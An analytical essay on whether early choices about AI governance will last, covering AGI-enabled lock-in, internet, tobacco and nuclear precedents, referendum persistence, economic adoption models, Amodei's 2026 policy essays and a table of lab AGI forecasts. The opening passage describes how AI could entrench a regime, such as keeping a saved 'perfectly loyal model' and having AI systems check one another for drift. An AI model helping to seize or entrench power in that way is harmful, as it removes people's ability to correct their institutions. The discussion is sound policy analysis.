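Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse, even if most people later want to. Past regimes that tried for it couldn't stop founders from dying, successors from changing course, soldiers from deserting or rivals from invading. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI could solve all of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the paper the best extended discussion of the subject.

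Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution could use AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Digital storage with error correction can preserve a detailed description of those goals indefinitely, without the gradual changes that affect laws and scriptures as each generation reinterprets them. AI systems could then carry out the goals and check one another for drift. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simple version, in which a regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. These measures would protect the institution from internal threats, but to resist external ones it would also need overwhelming economic and military power, which it might gain by conquest or by agreement among the major powers.

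Choices can become entrenched without a tyrant. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them and be unable to leave it a century later, even though both wanted to. A world government founded to manage dangerous technology might have a constitution that nobody could amend and no rival states to pressure it.

This shows that lock-in would be feasible for someone who had both AI that reliably did what they wanted and nearly all the power in the world, but not that anyone will have either. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued at length that this may be the most important century, treats lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

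Nearly all of these methods of lock-in need very advanced AI, so lock-in would happen around or after the arrival of AGI. Earlier choices matter because they affect who will then be able to lock something in. That is a strong reason for early rules against seizing power, especially as MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could seize power with AI well short of superintelligence. It's a much weaker reason to hurry over transparency reports or the labelling of AI-generated images.

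### Early choices about the internet and tobacco

Past cases can at least show how often early choices last, and why. The internet is a much-cited example. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, describes how the internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers saw the danger early, and a 1976 article had already documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it infected between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but nobody redesigned the network. By 2002 so many companies, agencies and users depended on it that its security flaws had, in the report's words, "effectively become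 locked in".

When many people build on top of a technical standard, replacing it means replacing what they have built, which gets harder every year. Parts of AI could become hard to change in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that early protocols for AI agents, such as those for proving whom an agent is acting for, could shape the technology much as early protocols shaped the internet. But a deadline for reporting incidents stays easy to change, because nobody builds on top of it.

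"Locked in" is also a bit strong. The foundations stayed insecure, but programmers fixed a great deal on top of them through better browsers and operating systems and rewards for people who report flaws. People have been able to live with the mistake, whatever it cost. That cost is hard to judge from the California report, which puts it in the "millions of dollars annually" but also gives consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States.

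Early internet law was much less durable than early internet engineering. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all encryption include a back door for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

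A law can be hard to change when someone profits from keeping it. The first federal rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of something stronger, and the weak federal rule then overrode tougher measures in the states. Stronger action came through litigation, which led the four largest companies to agree in 1998 to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The window for stronger action had therefore not closed in 1966, but over the three decades in between, smoking killed people who might have quit if the warnings had been honest.

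### The second chance with nuclear weapons

Nuclear control is probably the closest parallel to the argument about AI, because people made the same argument then. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

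The chance to limit nuclear weapons did not end in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and nearly every country has since joined it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the fifteen to twenty-five that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s.

But the second chance was smaller, because Baruch's plan would have left no country with nuclear weapons, while the 1968 treaty accepted the five existing arsenals in exchange for a promise to negotiate about disarmament. In the 22 years between them, the American and Soviet stockpiles had grown from a handful of bombs to tens of thousands, and the world had come close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. This fits the weak version of the argument well, since failing early did great harm and what people did later still mattered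 a great deal. It also shows that an early moment can be a bad time to seek agreement. The Soviet Union had little reason to sign a plan that it believed would preserve American superiority.

Whether AI would allow a similar second chance depends partly on whether it needs a physical input that governments can control. Kapoor and Narayanan note that even nuclear control has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. They see no such bottleneck in AI, where the techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. Others would answer that training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and that data centres are also hard to hide. If chips are a comparable bottleneck, governments could still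 impose controls fairly late. Otherwise, the nuclear case is falsely reassuring, because controls introduced 22 years after AGI could restrict very little.

### What happens after close votes

Cases like these are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember and write about the early choices that lasted. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff dealt with this by collecting more than 800 policies that American states had put to a referendum since 1900 and that were decided by less than 2.5 percentage points. A measure that gets 50.5 percent of the vote is on average much like one that gets 49.5 percent, and which of them becomes law is close to chance. If the narrow winners are much more likely than the narrow losers to be in force decades later, the vote itself must have made the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

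Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers. Most of the losers in force had passed in the first few decades after their defeat. Smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and of referendums abroad showed similar results, although proposals that failed in Congress often came back later in a weaker form.

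A study of votes on land conservation shows a similar pattern, in which some of the losers recover but most of the effect persists. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that towns where a measure narrowly failed went on to pass about 0.28 more measures than towns where one narrowly passed, and concluded that voters often reverse an initial defeat. But the towns that narrowly won started one measure ahead, so about 0.72 of that lead remained.

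This is good evidence for the third premise as it applies to ordinary legislation, but it's less helpful for AI. Freitas-Groff's explanation for the persistence is that voters and politicians mostly stopped thinking about a policy. Voters didn't seem to change their minds after living with it. Policies that were likely to attract more interest later were less persistent. AI policy is very unlikely to drop out of the news in the next decade, and the EU has already amended its AI Act, less than two years after it entered into force.

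The study also gives no reason to single out the next few years. A close vote was likely to have lasting effects in 1990, just as in 1910, so if persistence alone made a moment decisive, nearly every legislative session would be decisive. The states in the study went through two world wars and a depression, but elected legislatures and courts remained in charge throughout. The second premise is a forecast that they will stop being in charge. If that happens, a century of evidence about how laws persist under working institutions won't apply.

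### If AI spreads slowly

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any such break. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology like electricity and the internet. They argue that researchers can invent a new method suddenly, but that building products with it and getting people and organisations to use those products well both take decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and because mistakes in hospitals or courts can do serious harm.

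"AI as Normal Technology" reports that most of about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate during development but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat. Even where errors matter less, people start using AI well before they use it heavily. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

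If this is right, there is no particular year after which legislatures can no longer govern AI. They can regulate each serious use as it appears, and they will know more about it then than they do today. The 2024 figures are dated, and models can now complete far longer tasks. Greater capability doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though, because the argument is about how quickly organisations change.

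A more serious gap, which Kapoor and Narayanan have partly acknowledged, is that slow diffusion protects people from sudden unemployment but not from a criminal with a new tool. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of AI's economic effects in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the slowness with which organisations take up AI doesn't hold back attackers. To deal with such attacks, they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help with security for hospitals and schools.

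The same gap exists inside the labs. A lab can use a new model for AI research the day it exists, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and AI already writes most of the leading labs' code. A company that uses its own model internally has deployed it, so even if the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the whole argument about bargaining power could start from that internal use. A reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology* correctly points out that a gradual start doesn't show that the later effects will be gradual, though this doesn't show that they'll be sudden either.

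So the disagreement is largely about whether the danger comes from millions of users or from a handful. On the first view, governments have decades to act, while on the second they may have only until a few companies automate their own research. Even on the first view, early rules could last longer than they should. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that regulation might prematurely freeze business models and product categories, which assumes that early choices persist.

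### The period after AGI

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, also expects governments to have real power after AGI, and he finds the prospect alarming. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he predicts a gap, probably of some years, between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence. He thinks the most important decisions will come during this gap, because before then voters won't care enough to make serious policy on superintelligence possible, and no one will know enough to write it. He thinks states should still be able to control what happens, since frontier AI needs so much computing power and electricity that developers can't easily hide it.

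If so, the largest choices come after the supposed deadline, contrary to the strong version of the argument. Leicht regards most existing detailed proposals for governing superintelligence as wasted effort, or worse, because they have been easy to misinterpret.

Leicht wants governments to use the present to protect their ability to decide well later, by preparing for AI's effects on jobs, spreading access to AI more widely and getting people who understand the technology into government. He warns that by then AGI may have put large numbers of office workers out of a job, and countries without access to the best systems may be falling behind and feel threatened enough to start a war. Officials may no longer understand what they are regulating, and politicians will be ready to take drastic steps, some of them disastrous. He compares that situation to the building of the Vajont dam in Italy,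 where engineers under pressure to deliver ignored the warning signs and thousands of people died.

This is a persuasive version of the weak argument, but it depends on the length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Leicht acknowledges that most of his reasoning doesn't apply if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that superintelligence follows soon after AGI. He also measures the gap from deployment, and a lab could have AGI for some time before the public does. If it used that time to automate its research, superintelligence might exist before the mass unemployment that was supposed to get voters' attention. If the gap instead lasts ten years, voters and legislators will have several elections in which to correct their first reactions, and those years may not be so dangerous.

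### Crises, and help from AI itself

A crisis can reopen a window that seemed to have closed. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading when prices move too far too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor use this as an example of regulation catching up with automation. Similarly, the Cuban missile crisis helped produce the first treaty limiting nuclear tests less than a year later.

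Not every shock has that effect. The Morris worm led to a conviction but did not change the internet's foundations. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, and Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The Flash Crash was an unusually easy case because the damage was visible and mostly reversible, a regulator already had authority over the exchanges, and the exchanges also wanted the problem fixed.

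Anyone who relies on a crisis to reopen the window for AI governance assumes that people will survive it, notice it and still have the power to respond. A failed cyberattack on a power grid might meet all three conditions, but people might not survive an engineered pandemic. A slow transfer of power to whoever controls the best systems might never produce a crisis, because each step could be legal and even popular.

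AI might also help governments keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to forecast the effects of policies, check arguments, find bargains that both sides would accept and verify that both keep to them. If regulators speed up as much as developers do, fast progress would not end their chance to govern AI. Many of the decisions that worry people now would then be made by people with much better advice than anyone has today.

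But the advice only helps if officials are able and willing to use it. In 2025 the paper reported that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Politicians could already get better advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty instead. Some delays also aren't caused by a lack of analysis. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but the people affected still need time to object, and a legislature that skips that step loses some of its legitimacy.

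Access to AI matters even more than speed. If every ministry, court and opposition party has AI advisers as good as those of the labs, the balance of power might change very little. If only a few company executives or one head of government have them, the advisers would mostly help the people those institutions are supposed to restrain.

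## Whether rules written early can be good rules

The argument's fourth premise is that people can identify good choices now and get them adopted. This premise matters more if early rules last, because a bad rule may then last as long as a good one. Even if the best choices are much better than the worst, that difference is an opportunity only if people can tell which are which.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why it is hard to write good rules early in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To prevent harm, people have to know what a technology will do and still be able to change it. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have invested in the technology and everyone else has adjusted to it, so control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling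 quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

Electric and petrol cars, for example, competed at the start of the twentieth century, as Gans (2024) notes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. It would have been much easier to steer buyers towards electric cars in 1905 than it is today. But regulators had little reason to try, because nobody traced smog to car exhaust until the 1950s, as Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

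People who warn of a closing window rely on the fact that control gets harder over time. But the same dilemma should make them doubt that they know what to do now, because a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to control.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that people can later correct. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite his dilemma and ignore these remedies.

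### Where early control has worked

Parson, an environmental lawyer at UCLA, thinks the dilemma is real but less disabling than Collingridge suggests. A new technology can cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Regulators have also managed nuclear power and airlines well without predicting every accident, because a limited number of competent organisations run them and nearly everyone accepts the need for layers of protection. In the 1970s biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson admits that this research may have avoided catastrophe by luck.

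AI has some of these advantages. A pathogen made with a model's help is a familiar kind of danger, and only a few companies train frontier models, so regulators know whom to inspect. But Parson also lists AI among technologies that are too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. A rule for "AI" may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and developers can get around a fixed definition with small changes. Harms that depend on how people respond to a technology are especially hard to foresee.

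Early rules on weapons and the security of model weights are therefore more likely to succeed than early rules on jobs or education. Once a model's weights are public, regulators lose even the advantage of having few companies to inspect. Parson's closest comparison is to cheap gene-editing kits, where he thinks the only options are to intervene early in research and distribution or to hope for the best.

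### Amodei's account of 2023 to 2026

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied Collingridge's dilemma to AI law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company could see that AI might help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form these dangers would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. He argues that a detailed law would have run a high risk of creating pointless work while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write better-targeted rules.

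By June 2026 Amodei thought the time for those rules had come. His main example of what had changed was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat frontier AI posed to cybersecurity. He now wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

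Part of his evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He says that a fixed list of requirements is very likely to include some that matter little but take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, and to leave out some of the biggest risks. He doesn't say how he arrived at 95 percent, which may only be a figure of speech. But he says Anthropic has run into the problem several times, and a company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

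The bills of 2024 only partly fit Amodei's account. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, already covered weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would have required outside audits. Legislators had therefore identified much the same dangers he listed two years later. They lacked reliable tests, but a law can name the dangers and let a regulator choose the tests.

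Amodei made a similar argument about pausing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). An open letter in March 2023 had asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

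If Amodei is right, people who said in 2023 that time was running out were too early, at least about a pause and detailed safety rules. The useful moment came about three years later, after Brundage's end-of-2025 deadline for comprehensive American regulation.

However, research is only one use for extra time. The 2023 letter asked labs and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Much of that work might have needed stronger models, but lawmaking and diplomacy take time regardless of what models can do. If treaty negotiations had been under way, an extra six months in 2023 could have been as useful to them as an extra six months in 2026. Amodei says he found it hard at the time to convince most policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, which gives some reason to doubt that governments would have been negotiating.

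A simple inequality shows the difficulty. Let *K* be the date when people know enough to write a good rule, *L* the time it takes to pass the rule and put it into effect, and *C* the date when control becomes too hard. A good rule arrives in time only if

*K* + *L* ≤ *C*

In Amodei's account, *K* is 2026, Congress can take several years to act, and powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two. Suppose *L* is three years and governments lose control when powerful AI arrives in 2028. The rule then takes effect in 2029, a year too late. If governments keep their power for several years after AGI, as Leicht expects, the rule would still take effect in time.

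Amodei's proposals show how quickly a measure can go from premature to urgent. In June he wrote that more aggressive rules might become necessary, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". By September he wanted to slow the whole industry, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Legislators who wait for each danger to become clear may have only a few months to act before it is too late.

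Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei still underestimates how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and calls for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. If Lifland is right, a measure that gives people more time can be worth adopting before anyone knows what the final safety rules should be.

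### Groundwork

One reply to the charge that the early warnings were premature is that early groundwork made later action possible. Amodei describes transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on jobs as steps that "preserve optionality", meaning they leave governments able to do more later. Winter and Bullock make a broader case in *Radical Optionality*. They accept that governments may lock in poor rules by acting too early or miss their chance by acting too late, so they want governments to start now on building the capacity to regulate.

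Groundwork mainly reduces *L*. A regulator that already has technical staff, agreed definitions and the power to demand information can start testing models much sooner than one that has to be created. The Trump administration lacked that preparation when it froze Anthropic's models in June 2026. Groundwork can also bring *K* forward if companies' reports reveal problems that outsiders would otherwise miss.

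There is less evidence that groundwork caused the change of mood in 2026. Amodei says policymakers became more willing to act because they could see what the models did. The first state transparency law had been in effect for only a few months. The early laws have helped legislators in a more modest way, since Illinois could build on New York's text.

So the warnings of 2023 seem to support building institutions more than writing detailed rules. But the case for building institutions depends much less on when AGI arrives. Skilled regulators would be useful whether AGI came in 2028 or 2045, though a government that expected it in 2028 would have to hire them faster.

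### What economic models recommend

Economists have studied the closely related question of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but people become more confident that it won't with each year that passes without one. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

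A sector should adopt the new technology when

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output today, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from disaster, which is the product of the probability that the technology is disastrous (μ), the rate at which a disaster would then occur (λ), the chance of being unable to switch back (η), and the long-run loss in the brackets. That loss depends on the damage δ, the growth rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ, and the rate ρ at which people discount the future.

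In the model, sectors should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster strikes, and a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year. Learning is slow in this example, so after 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous is still about 8 percent.

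If growth rises to 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. When potential damage is large, faster growth calls for slower adoption because it makes a permanent mistake much more harmful, while a short delay sacrifices little of the long-run benefit. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes on use, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

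Several changes to the assumptions weaken or reverse these results. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster. If regulators can prevent misuse, faster adoption can also be best. The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), questions the assumption that people learn about harm simply by waiting, and assumes instead that some harms appear only when people use the technology.

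For example, suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. Ignoring discounting, the expected result of adopting it in the first period is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But full use reveals whether it is harmful. If people can stop using it, they continue only in the 60 percent of cases where it is safe, which adds 0.6, so the total is 0.4 and adoption is worthwhile. If they can't stop, the harmful cases subtract another 0.8, so the total is −0.4 and adoption isn't worthwhile.

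The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of early adoption in Gans's model. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist someone who would not.

| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Faster | Slower for optimists; often faster for pessimists |
| Through laboratory tests | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

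Neither model shows when to pass a law. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate (4 percent in their example), so their numbers don't apply to the explosive growth some people expect from AGI.

The models help explain the disagreement about whether a pause in 2023 would have helped. It would have been useful if people learn just by waiting, but it would have delayed the discovery of harms if they learn from widespread use. Amodei's bacteria comparison implies that what people can learn depends on how capable AI systems are, so the value of a pause depends on when it happens.

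The models also give reason to treat different risks differently. Testers can look for weapons-related abilities before an AI system's release, and nobody can take back published weights, so there is a good case for delaying release. AI's effects on schools are hard to see in a laboratory, and a school can at least partly reverse its policy, so the case for trying AI and correcting mistakes is stronger there.

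In another paper, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology early, because the prospect of paying changes their choices in advance. This favours legal liability for many ordinary harms, but the argument is less convincing for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

### Whether regulators can keep up

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second.

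In the first round, 81 percent of participants thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One expert observed that the EU's AI Act had taken years to draft, yet many people still saw it as rushed and too early. One participant warned that if regulators waited for widespread adoption, the market might settle into an unsafe state that was even harder to change. Another thought the idea that law lags behind technology was overstated, because laws set out values that new technologies have to respect.

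The experts cared more about enforcement than drafting. When asked what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changed, 84 percent said resources for regulators were important, and 67 percent called them very important. Only 61 percent thought a technology-neutral definition of AI was important. This is encouraging for people who want early rules, because a rough law with a capable regulator may do better than a carefully worded one that nobody enforces.

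The survey is weak evidence of how well regulators perform, though. It recorded the opinions of a small group, and only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have produced more faith in formal regulation.

### What premature rules cost

Early rules can protect the companies that already lead an industry. For example, a $5 million audit would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million, but half the revenue of one that brings in $10 million. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest requirements.

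The leading companies also have an advantage when officials write rules early, because at that stage the companies know the technology best. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed his plan for regulating AI companies. This is a reason to examine the plan carefully, but it doesn't show that the plan would keep competitors out.

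Rules can also regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and organised it around the uses of AI. One of the experts in the Delphi study said this approach initially couldn't handle general-purpose models well, and legislators had to add separate rules for them. Ojanen and colleagues warn that regulation of computing power could also quickly become obsolete if models become more efficient.

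Bad rules may be hard to remove. Nothing in Freitas-Groff's study of referendums suggests that only the good policies lasted. A weak rule can also block a better one, as the first federal cigarette warning did. The EU's quick amendment of its AI Act suggests that AI laws may be easier to change. But the EU used the amendment to delay some of the rules, so the flexibility that lets lawmakers correct a law also lets them weaken it.

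Parson recommends that governments act early when waiting would be too dangerous, but give expert regulators the power to tighten, loosen or redirect the rules as they learn. He acknowledges that this would move some authority from elected legislatures to technical agencies. Giving regulators this power would also make the fourth premise easier to defend but the third harder, because it matters much less whether legislators get a rule right in 2027 if regulators can easily correct it in 2032.

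## What the labs have predicted and how it turned out

The argument's first premise, that AGI may well arrive within a few years, relies heavily on dates given by leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of those dates haven't arrived yet, so the leaders' record consists mainly of narrower predictions, such as how much code AI would write by a given month.

### What "powerful AI" means

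Apart from Musk, Anthropic has named the nearest dates, and it has described what it expects in the most detail. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeats the definition from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. By this definition, powerful AI is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, from ordering materials to directing experiments, with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when needed. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each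 at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

This is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI, because it compares AI with the best people rather than with people in general. It is also vague in places. "Tasks that take weeks" could mean weeks of a person's time or weeks of the model's, and a model that works at ten times human speed would do ten weeks of human work in one. The blogger jessicata collects and scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, and one reader there took the Nobel clause to cover only what a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks. On that reading, powerful AI needn't make Nobel-level discoveries, which take years.

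Some of the description is already true. Amodei gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do, and in 2026 models proved some that had been open for decades. Other parts are clearly not true yet. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

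### The forecasts and their deadlines

The table lists the labs' main estimates and several shorter-range predictions. Most of the wording comes from jessicata's list, Amodei's essays and the footnotes to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in November 2025. Here, "expect", "probably" and "likely" are taken to mean a probability above 50 percent, while "could" is not given a number.

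| Speaker and date | Wording | Target | Implied probability | Deadline | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2011; repeated 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" (2025) | AGI | 50% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | AI smarter than any one person | Above 50% | End of 2025 | Missed |
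| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | None given | None | Hasn't arrived |
| Anthropic blog post, March 2025 | "we expect" powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI | Above 50% | Mid-2027 at the latest | Open |
| Anthropic submission to the White House, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI | None given | None | Hasn't arrived |
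| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Powerful AI | Perhaps 80% | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Share of code | Above 50% | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "may be" writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | Share of code | None given | March 2026 | Apparently not reached |
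| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | AGI, undefined | Above 50% | January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 2025 | "probably like 3-5 years away" | AGI that can invent new scientific hypotheses | Above 50% | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Musk, 2025 | "next year for sure", if not this year | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | Near 100% | End of 2026 | Not met, with 26 days left |
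| OpenAI, 2025 | "we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | Scientific discoveries | Above 50% | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "automated research intern" | Internal goal | None given | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Internal goal | None given | March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | None given | None | Hasn't arrived |
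| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely" if scaling continues "for only a year or two longer" | Powerful AI | Above 50%, on that condition | Mid-2028 | Open |

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in a submission on the government's AI plan, that powerful AI "could" emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Its blog post about the submission that month said "we expect" instead of "could", and attributed the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. People who say that Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027 are quoting the blog post, the strongest of the three statements.

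The forecast was more than one careless sentence in a blog post. The submission also said without qualification that someone would build powerful AI before the administration's term ends in January 2029, which Greenblatt reads as a probability of perhaps 80 percent. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that early 2027 was still roughly the company's view. Greenblatt knew of nobody else at Anthropic with timelines as short as Clark's and Amodei's, although he thought many staff expected only somewhat longer.

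OpenAI's dates for automated research are goals, and a company can set a goal that it thinks it will probably miss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Hassabis sets an unusually demanding test for his forecast. He wants a system that could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, or posed a problem as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, not one that can only prove theorems other people have stated.

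Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has the steadiest record. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 he noted that this now meant even odds within three years. He kept the same date even though the way people build AI had changed several times. His consistency doesn't make the estimate right, but it is one of the few from the labs that long predate having a product to sell.

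### How far Anthropic's date has moved

Critics often complain that AGI is always predicted to be two years away. One can check this for Anthropic by taking the earliest date in each of its statements and counting how far away that date was when Anthropic made the statement.

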